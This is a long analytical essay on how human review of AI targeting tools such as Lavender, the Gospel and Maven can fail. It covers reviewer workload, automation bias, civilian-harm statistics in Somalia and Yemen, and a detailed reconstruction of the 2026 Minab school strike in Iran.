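A person in the loop may still be unable to intervene. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that people may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every relevant step, react too slowly, or defer to the machine out of automation bias. To judge a target nomination rather than merely confirm it, a reviewer needs evidence independent of the software, time to examine that evidence, knowledge of how the software tends to fail, and the authority to refuse.

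Wood and Rebera give an example of a check that works. Object-recognition software flags an unarmed man as a threat, a person looks at the video and sees that he has no weapon, and nothing further happens. The video is useful because it shows directly what the software got wrong. A score based on phone records comes with no such direct evidence. If a man has given his phone to his brother, ten careful reviewers can reread the records and all miss it, though a recent recording of the phone's user might let a single reviewer catch it.

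Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues that approving a finished target profile isn't a real legal judgement. The rules on distinction and proportionality require an understanding of the particular situation, and in her view software removes that context when it turns data into a profile ready for attack. A tool that only displays information leaves the judgement to people. Her argument is convincing for a reviewer who receives only a name, a score and a location. It is too sweeping if applied to all software that proposes targets, because an army can attach the original reports and any contrary evidence to the profile, or send a drone to look again. The reviewer would then have evidence to judge, but would still need a reason to examine it.

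A reviewer needs time to read the evidence, but more time does not guarantee a better decision. The adviser on the Vincennes needed only to glance at his console, but he did not because he saw no reason to doubt his colleagues.

Knowing a system's typical errors helps a reviewer identify the few cases in which she should overrule a system that is usually better than she is. For example, she might know that a model confuses tankers with launchers in poor light, or that interference can create a false missile track. Such facts are more useful to her than understanding how a large neural network produces its output. She does not need that understanding, and Wood and Rebera think it may be impossible even for the network's developers.

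Wood and Rebera argue that people with good character, trained practical judgement and enough knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly even if its workings are opaque. Their strongest point is that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters whom the law allows soldiers to attack but miss a moral reason to spare them, and no developer could train it on every such reason. Intuition is less dependable for deciding whether a target is genuine. The crew of the Vincennes, who had heard repeated warnings about Iranian F-14s, misjudged the situation.

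A reviewer's authority to refuse a recommendation depends partly on procedure. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army tells its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting mistakes, not an individual's automation bias. They apply a similar distinction to Lavender. Citing the Washington Post, they think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a more sceptical reviewer could have changed little without permission to apply a stricter standard.

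Reviewers also need to know that they can reject a recommendation without being penalized. If every refusal requires a written explanation and every approval takes one click, officers will soon come to favor approval. Punishing people afterwards may not help much. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

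To test whether its reviewers are exercising judgment, an army could mix nominations it knows to be false into an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. Approval rates in real operations are much less informative, because a 98% approval rate could result from excellent nominations or from poor review.

### Explanations and training as remedies

One common proposal is to make software explain its recommendations, but the evidence on this is mixed. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs get users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

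Explaining a score like those used in Gaza could plausibly make it more convincing without adding any evidence. Suppose the software shows that a man scored high because he changed phones three times and belongs to a group chat with a known fighter. Both statements may be true and have innocent causes, and both facts were already counted in the score, but the recommendation now sounds better supported than a bare number did. It would be more useful to tell the reviewer that the score depends mostly on one phone, whose owner nobody has confirmed since March, because the reviewer could check that.

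Training is a more promising remedy, but the evidence for it is also incomplete. The cadets did better than the civilians, but the researchers did not assign training at random, and the academy selects its students. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about the effect of limited knowledge, a one-day introduction to AI could even do harm by making officers more trusting before further study made them more careful. Their data cannot settle this because they compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned.

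The US Army changed its Patriot training after 2003. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions, and crews now practise with incidents like those in Iraq and learn to question the system's classifications. This training seems better than a general warning about automation bias, since it teaches operators what a failure looks like and what to do about it. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not substantially longer than before and still fell short of what research on expertise suggests such a complex job requires.

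After more than 35 years working with Patriot, he doubts that training can fully solve the problem. People are very poor at staying vigilant while a machine does the work, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

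Air defence is an extreme case. Staff who vet a deliberate target do not have to wait for an alarm, and they can read the file, request another image and return to the case the next day, so training may help them more than it helps a missile crew. Hawley's doubts apply more strongly to people who review dynamic targets, and to any reviewer who has to approve hundreds of sound recommendations before seeing a bad one.

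## What speed and volume do to review, and to civilians

Staff can review recommendations more carefully when fewer arrive and more people share the work. Armed forces and their suppliers often announce how many targets their software produces, but they seldom say how many people check them.

The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, who said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel generated 100 a day once the army switched it on. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished in the NZ Herald, reports this comparison. Taken literally, these figures mean that output rose 730-fold. But the older process required at least two independent sources for each target, then validation by a senior officer and a military lawyer, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The army also did not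 strike everything the software proposed. At 100 a day, an 11-day war would yield 1,100 targets, and an Israeli commander said that data science had helped to hit 450 in the 11-day war of 2021.

Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. But Kahn and colleagues call the two teams' performance comparable. Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people had to approve them all in that hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

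Manson told Democracy Now! that AI was not the only reason US forces could hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. In a clip on the same programme, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. In 2003, he said, half that number had taken 50 to 100 people six months. Even working around the clock for two weeks, one person would have had only about ten minutes per target. Sankar sells the software and has every reason to choose a striking example, but this estimate rests on his own figures rather than a critic's.

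The table shows how much work 1,000 reviews would take at different speeds.

| Time per target | Hours of work for 1,000 targets | Teams needed to finish in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 209 |

Reviewing about 1,000 targets in a day would take 21 teams working round the clock if each review lasted half an hour, but one person could finish in under six hours at 20 seconds per target.

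Many of the 1,000 Iranian targets hit on the first day were probably deliberate targets that staff had vetted over months. The total measures how fast aircraft and missiles reached them and doesn't show that anyone reviewed 1,000 targets in a day. The strain on review may have come later. The Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets in roughly the first month, about 350 a day, and a growing share of those must have been new.

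### The 20-second claim

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one of Abraham's six sources, who said that he did dozens of these reviews a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officer called B. similarly said that staff made checks at first but later needed only a few seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that this testimony partly agrees with the IDF's account of its procedures. In both accounts, a person acts after the software's initial assessment, but what that person does is disputed.

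The Washington Post later reported a much wider range. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about the seconds-long reviews on this reporting.

The same investigation supports the substance of the allegation, so those doubts go too far. According to two people familiar with the work, at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, as Abraham's source had described. Reviews of 20 seconds probably did happen, but they probably weren't the norm across the army. Nobody outside the army knows how many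 of the 37,000 names received each kind of review, so neither account can be shown to be typical.

The army could have spent longer on each review despite the number of names. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so an officer who did "dozens" a day could have spent far longer on each unless other duties filled his shift. The Post also reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre round the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any time, and a quarter of those did nothing but vet Lavender's names, they could have given all 37,000 names half an hour each in about a month, but the army chose to work faster.

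### How checking gets thinner

Review can lose most of its value without anyone being careless or biased, because each person responds sensibly to what they can see. For example, an officer might find that the second source has confirmed the first in each of her last 200 cases, so she stops waiting for it. Her successor learns the shorter check as the normal one. Their commander sees more targets and no increase in complaints, partly because a strike on the wrong man looks like a success until someone investigates who he was.

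Four changes could push an organisation along this path. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

The number of targets becomes the measure of good work. In Israel, sources in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* said that the emphasis was on quantity and that the army judged staff by how many targets they produced. Their account fits the earlier testimony about lower thresholds on days when targets ran short. For the United States there are only hints, such as officials and suppliers advertising decisions per hour. CIGI argues that human judgement becomes procedural when success means speed and scale. This prediction is plausible, but the article includes no measurements to test it.

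Refusing a target also becomes more work than approving one, though this is an inference, because nominating a target in Maven takes one click but there is no public account of what rejecting one involves. The effect could be large even with a perfect reviewer. Suppose an officer has two hours to decide on 60 nominations, and an approval takes one minute but a refusal takes ten because she must write down her reasons. She has time to refuse six. If 12 of the nominations are wrong and she recognises all of them, six still go through. In Israel's older process, the work fell on whoever wanted to add a target, who had to find the second source and satisfy the lawyer. Halving the required evidence made approval easier, and may have done as much damage as any paperwork attached to refusals.

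Analysts may also lose the skill to do the work without the software, though the evidence covers staffing rather than skill. According to the Post's sources, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, engineering and technology roles made up 60% of its staff, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of its language software misinterpreted slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit, though an analyst with good Arabic might. The remaining analysts probably also got less practice, but nobody seems to have tested them. Two former commanders blame the emphasis on technology for the failure to foresee the attack of 7 October. They may be right, but they also have an interest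 in blaming their successors.

Finally, the accepted standard of checking falls. This effect has the best support, because several witnesses describe the move from two sources to one and sometimes to none. One of the Post's sources thought that halving the work was acceptable in a war, and that the trouble began when people "sometimes cut all the work". Someone with authority changed the two-source rule, but soldiers may have extended the same logic without permission when they dropped the remaining source. An inquiry would need to separate the two changes, since different people would have to answer for them.

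Senior commanders could not easily have noticed the change from the reports they received. Former officials told the Post that the reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew.

A rival explanation is that Israeli policy changed and the army merely used the software to carry it out. On 9 October 2023 a military spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". By the military's own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were what it calls "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that such attacks aim to put pressure on civilians, while the air force said that every one had a legitimate military target. Either way, an army that counts a tower block as a target because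 half a floor has some link to Hamas can fill a target list without machine learning. The software probably mattered most afterwards, when the prepared list ran low and, according to the Post, the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue. Without it, the army would have had to slow down or choose its targets by cruder means.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's backers hoped it would protect civilians as well as speed up targeting. Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of this in Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept. Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the resulting figures.

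| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect volume and 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is statistically weak, because the difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily be chance.

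The counts also depend on the quality of the reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence, while US forces admit to five. The 25 and 79 deaths total 104 in four years, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign. The new analysis therefore probably includes more weakly sourced incidents, unless Airwars has since revised its assessments.

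The biggest difficulty in attributing the rise to Maven is that the rules changed at about the same time as the technology. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and does not claim that Maven caused the rise.

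Airwars' records might allow a better test. The looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so those months count as "before Maven" even though the new policy already applied. Comparing them with the months after December 2017 would hold the rules roughly constant. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, the policy would be the more likely cause. If they rose only in 2018, there would be more reason to suspect Maven. The numbers would be small, and commanders may have taken months to use their new freedom, but this comparison would still be more informative than the present one.

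The types of target could also have changed. A strike on a house in a village usually puts more civilians at risk than one on a parked vehicle on an empty road, whatever software found the target. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study of 884 US and coalition air operations, which also used Airwars data. The study linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept, and found that night attacks accounted for the largest share of casualties. At night, a wanted man is more likely to be at home with his family. Readers of a before-and-after count that ignores the hour and place of each strike could mistake a change in targets or timing for an effect of AI.

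### The van at Barisha

One case shows how better detection can lead to deaths. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

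As far as the account shows, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal error was to treat that vehicle as a threat, and more accurate image recognition would not have corrected it. With worse software, the three men might have driven home unnoticed. Finding more vehicles makes an attack more precise only if someone can also find out who is inside, and there may be no time for this during a raid. But a missed vehicle could have carried fighters towards the American troops, so the commander had good reason to want the detection.

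### Yemen in 2024 and 2025

In Yemen, the sharp rise in civilian deaths came after US forces had begun to use Maven. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said AI had helped find rocket launchers there, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air raids, counts 21 civilians killed in the 12 months of the US-led campaign that began in January 2024, and at least 238 in the 53 days of Operation Rough Rider, from March to May 2025.

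Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the civilian death toll of Rough Rider at 224 or more. Airwars counted 258 civilians killed by US strikes in Yemen from 2002 to 2024, according to The Guardian. Other tallies for Rough Rider are lower. The Yemeni group Mwatana estimates 208 and the Pentagon acknowledges 153, according to Common Dreams, while the conflict monitor ACLED found 131, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*.

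Deaths per strike are even less certain, because the organisations disagree about what to count as a strike. ACLED counts 461 strikes and the Yemen Data Project 339, and their figures work out to 0.28 and 0.70 deaths per strike respectively. That gap is far wider than the change in Somalia. Comparing a "before" figure from one monitor with an "after" figure from another could therefore make AI appear to raise or lower deaths per strike, depending on which monitor was used for which period.

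The clearest change between the two campaigns was the choice of targets. Two attacks caused 148 of the 153 civilian deaths the Pentagon acknowledges, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre. Most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff. Commanders meant to hit the port, so a more accurate image model would not have saved the people working there. The attack on the detention centre may have involved a different kind of error, such as a failure to establish who was inside. Airwars interprets the higher toll as a sign that American policy changed.

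Maven's introduction cannot explain the jump, because US forces already had it during the first campaign. But Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven's user base had more than quadrupled since early 2024, so US forces may have relied on it more heavily in the second campaign, and it could have helped them strike faster.

### The case for precision, and how to test it

Defenders of these systems have a good argument, which the casualty counts do not refute, that an army has less need to bomb homes if software helps it find more rocket launchers. A launcher in a field is a clearer military target than a junior fighter's family home. The Israeli military trained software to search thousands of satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide buried rockets, and a former officer told the Post that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

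Staff could also use some of the time saved for better checks. If a week means 40 hours, they could spend four hours verifying the launcher and still finish almost nine times faster than before. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America adds that finding enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and therefore less deadly. One of Maven's supporters told Manson that the US regularly makes mistakes in war, and that the proper comparison is with those mistakes, not with perfection.

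All of this depends on what the army does with the gain. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike and the army triples its strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. The additional strikes may bring real military advantage, and each may be lawful, but the greater precision has not spared civilians overall. Misztal's argument also assumes that the war ends sooner. Gaza is not an encouraging example. Israel used these tools heavily there, and the war had lasted 14 months when he made the argument, although nobody can know how long it would have lasted without them.

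To measure AI's effect on civilian harm, researchers would need a record for each strike of whether AI proposed the target, helped to confirm it or played no part. They would also need the type of target, the rules in force, the time of day, the forecast of civilian harm and an independent count of the dead. They could then compare similar strikes with and without AI. Because Maven spread gradually, they could also compare units that received it early with units that did not yet have it, which would remove much of the effect of policy changes that applied to both. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians takes about 900 strikes in each group. There were 217 strikes in Somalia in total. The Iran war had thousands, but if nearly all of them relied on Maven, there would be few strikes without it for comparison.

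The US military says it cannot currently supply even the first item on that list. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Moore said Maven had helped find them, with a person checking every step. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a strike hit it. Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was involved. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

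The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. Copying that notice into the strike file would be a small change, and it would at least let investigators sort strikes by whether they used such products.

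## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and could share only some of what they knew. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than one disastrous decision. Most other public information about events inside the American command also comes from unnamed people, who spoke to CNN, Reuters and Semafor.

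Nobody has completed a final count of the dead. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Local authorities counted at least 156, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials put the toll above 175.

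### From military compound to school

The school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier, presumably correctly, but the site later changed. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times dates a wall between the school and the rest of the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures examined by Bloomberg suggest that the school had complete walls and separate entrances by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

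Two organisations could have corrected the old entry by comparing an old picture of the site with a new one. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied the outdated information, according to CNN's sources, and US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains the target list. Albergotti calls the changes subtle and says that reviewers who did not compare the pictures had little reason to doubt the site was military, but the football pitch and painted walls in the 2018 picture should at least have prompted a question. The work would not have been enormous, since 13 analysts spending half an hour on each site could check 1,000 targets in a working week. The full list was probably much longer, but the two organisations had about nine years.

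One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Stopping the strike after that required no new intelligence, because a supervisor could have had the remarks copied into the database, or the managers of the two systems could have linked them. The analyst's exact wording is not public. If the note mentioned new walls but no school, a reader might still have considered the site military, but the note would have shown that the entry needed checking. AI did not cause this failure, and a program that combines intelligence could not have displayed the note without receiving it.

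### The rush to finish the target list

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials did not make clear whether the software ranked the site or people chose it. They said staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, and that Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes.

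The United States set this pace itself. No Iranian launcher at Minab was about to fire, so lack of time is a poor excuse for a short check. Commanders could have attacked the naval base but held off striking any building whose use nobody had recently confirmed. This would also have addressed the possible objection that surprise saves lives among one's own forces, and that leaving the base out of the first wave would have given its crews time to disperse.

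The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If this is accurate, it was probably the clearest missed opportunity, because someone had already raised the problem and commanders only had to act on it. However, the warnings seem to have been about the intelligence in general, and there is no public evidence that anyone warned the commanders about a school in Minab.

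### The alert that did not come

Officials in the inquiry said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. This looks like an error of omission, in which staff take the absence of a warning as evidence that a record is current.

Central Command's leaders could have prevented this misunderstanding by telling staff what Maven did and did not check. They could also have tested Maven by entering a target they knew to be outdated and seeing what happened. The former senior officers who now work for Palantir and keep the software running inside the command's headquarters could probably have helped. Palantir could also have built a check for outdated targets before the war.

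A human review should have followed. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck a deliberate target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new pictures of Minab, or how carefully reviewers looked at the site when they had more than 1,000 first-day targets. A reviewer who relied on the same old record would have confirmed the mistake. To catch it, someone would have had to open a recent picture or search for the site online.

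A collateral damage estimate would probably not have revealed the error either. The estimate would normally have left out the children, because the staff who made it thought they were looking at a naval facility.

### No review by civilian-protection staff

The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff in total, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. The command had said in 2025 that its team would continue. Military Times, citing Politico, places the cuts in February 2026, which would be only weeks before the war.

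Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. The cuts mattered because one specialist who spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need more than 12 weeks, while a team of ten could finish in a little over one. The planning decision mattered too, because even ten specialists cannot question a target that nobody shows them. Hegseth could have kept the teams, and the command's leaders could have shown the remaining specialist at least the sites closest to homes and public buildings.

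Such a review was routine but not mandatory. Bloomberg's reporters consider it unclear whether one would have raised doubts about Minab. It seems to have had a better chance of doing so than most other checks, because these specialists start by mapping the civilians around a target, while other reviewers mostly start from a record that describes the target as military. Someone looking for schools in Minab could have found the school's website.

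### The missiles

The launch crews were probably the people least able to stop the strike once the order reached them. Crews who fire a cruise missile at coordinates do not see the target first, so they would not notice a playground there. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, has no inside knowledge of the strike but told Military Times that it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates".

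Matviyuk thought the main problem was how close the school was to the military site. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, later found instead that the school itself was the intended point of impact and that survivors described two hits. By its account, the damage therefore came from neither a stray missile nor the attack on the base next door. If that is right, the mistake was the choice of target, and a more accurate weapon would not have helped.

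### Whether AI was to blame

Many people immediately suspected AI. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. Six days later, Albergotti reported that humans were at fault, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In September, the officials in the inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

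These claims concern different parts of the process. People created the entry for Minab and failed to update it, so Albergotti's sources were right about where the false information came from. The officials quoted in September did not dispute that, but complained that staff who should have questioned the entry left the job to Maven. Palantir can therefore be right that Maven did not malfunction, since software that works as designed can still contribute to a disaster if its users overestimate what it does.

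Palantir's legal position aside, its denial is weaker as an answer to the charge of over-reliance. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. Palantir had people inside the headquarters, so it had some chance to notice such expectations, although nobody has shown that it did.

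The evidence of over-reliance also has gaps. The officials said that "some" personnel expected too much of Maven, but not whether these people handled the Minab site or which function fell short of their expectations. Parts of Maven are fairly ordinary software for maps and databases, so an officer who trusts a record because it appears on a well-organised screen has relied on a computer, but not necessarily on AI. Everyone involved also has an interest in shifting blame, officers to the software and software companies to the data. Albergotti quotes Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who could be expected to defend it. But Shanahan also warned in the same article that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs, which is roughly what the inquiry is said to have found six months later.

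Albergotti's claim that AI could have caught the error has since gained some support. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they have already found some anomalies, but this does not show that they would have saved the school. They could not have read the 2019 note if it remained in a separate system, although they might have found the website if they could search the internet. They also give staff more reason to expect a warning, which makes a missed error more dangerous. Central Command would need to measure how many outdated records the new functions miss and tell its staff the result.

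It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Armies made such mistakes long before machine learning. In a July letter, US senators compared Minab with the American bombing of a shelter in Iraq in 1991, which killed more than 400 civilians. A headquarters without Maven could also have relied on an outdated entry and chosen the same building. But it would have worked more slowly and prepared fewer targets for the first day, and it might have postponed some until it could check them. Whether Minab would have been among those postponed depends on its place in the ranking, which remains secret.

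### Denials, letters and a long inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials in the inquiry. On 5 March Reuters reported that a preliminary military investigation also indicated US responsibility. President Trump nevertheless suggested that month that Iran might have carried out the strike, on the grounds that "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Other nations do have them, but the UN mission points out that the United States is the only party to this war that does. On 24 June Trump said, "I don't think it was us". On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

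Members of Congress and human rights groups pressed for answers from the start. The House Democrats' letter followed a similar one from 46 Senate Democrats. In late March Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime, saying the US appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. Around the same time Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director of Central Command, told a panel in Washington that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer.

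The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whose findings reached the command in April, according to CNN's sources. An official attributed the further delay to layers of mistakes that went back years and needed more examination, which is plausible given the site's history. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency in May but said the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN experts say the school was next to a naval complex, and they found no information that anyone used it for military purposes. The walled-off school was not a lawful target even if the base beside it was.

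By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the DIA to do its usual full analysis of the strike. That analysis combines satellite images with other intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider operation. CNN's sources gave two explanations, neither supported by documents. One source said the DIA could not do the analysis while the independent investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities and the agency's director lost his job.

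The secrecy could also have done harm. CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a few officers see the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information. Outdated entries are rarely isolated, so if the people preparing later strikes did not learn how the Minab record had gone uncorrected, they may have kept trusting others like it.

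On 13 July more than two dozen senators, led by the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. They wanted an unclassified version for the public and a plan for specific corrections. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing.

### The UN mission's finding

On 4 March, the UN mission expressed deep shock at the strike, according to The Kathmandu Post (2026). On 17 September, the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding covers the Minab strike and a second strike on the same day as Minab, which killed 22 civilians at a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd. Central Command denies striking Lamerd.

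The mission concluded that American forces aimed at the building without doing everything feasible to verify that it was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. It did not accuse the United States of knowingly attacking children. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the experts as saying that the US acted recklessly, while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

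The claim that the US was aware of the risk is the hardest to support from public evidence. According to the officials, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the officer who approved the strike may never have heard of them. CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings is the best public sign that someone senior knew the intelligence was unreliable, though that person may not have known this about the intelligence on this building. That may be enough to establish that a state as a whole acted recklessly, but a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew, and to a higher standard than reasonable grounds.

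The UN report is also not fully independent of the press, because the mission attributed the strike to the US partly on the basis of news reports about the preliminary American inquiry, as well as the type of missile. Unlike the other accounts, the report claims that the US acted on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If this is true, someone had received new information about the site shortly before the strike and had a fresh reason to look at it, so the target was more than an old entry that went unnoticed.

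The Trump administration dismissed the report. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a White House spokesperson said that the Human Rights Council, the UN body that set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the US had withdrawn from the council. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school. The council discussed the report on 21 September, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The findings do not bind the United States, but courts could eventually use them.

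### Still no public report

Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who said in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The timing was not final, and a Pentagon official again said that the investigation was ongoing. Central Command, meanwhile, held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian deaths in Iran and an "apparent lack of action and accountability". Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, also called for openness.

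As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report, disciplined anyone over Minab or offered the families compensation. It may have taken some of these steps in secret, where the families and the public could not judge them.

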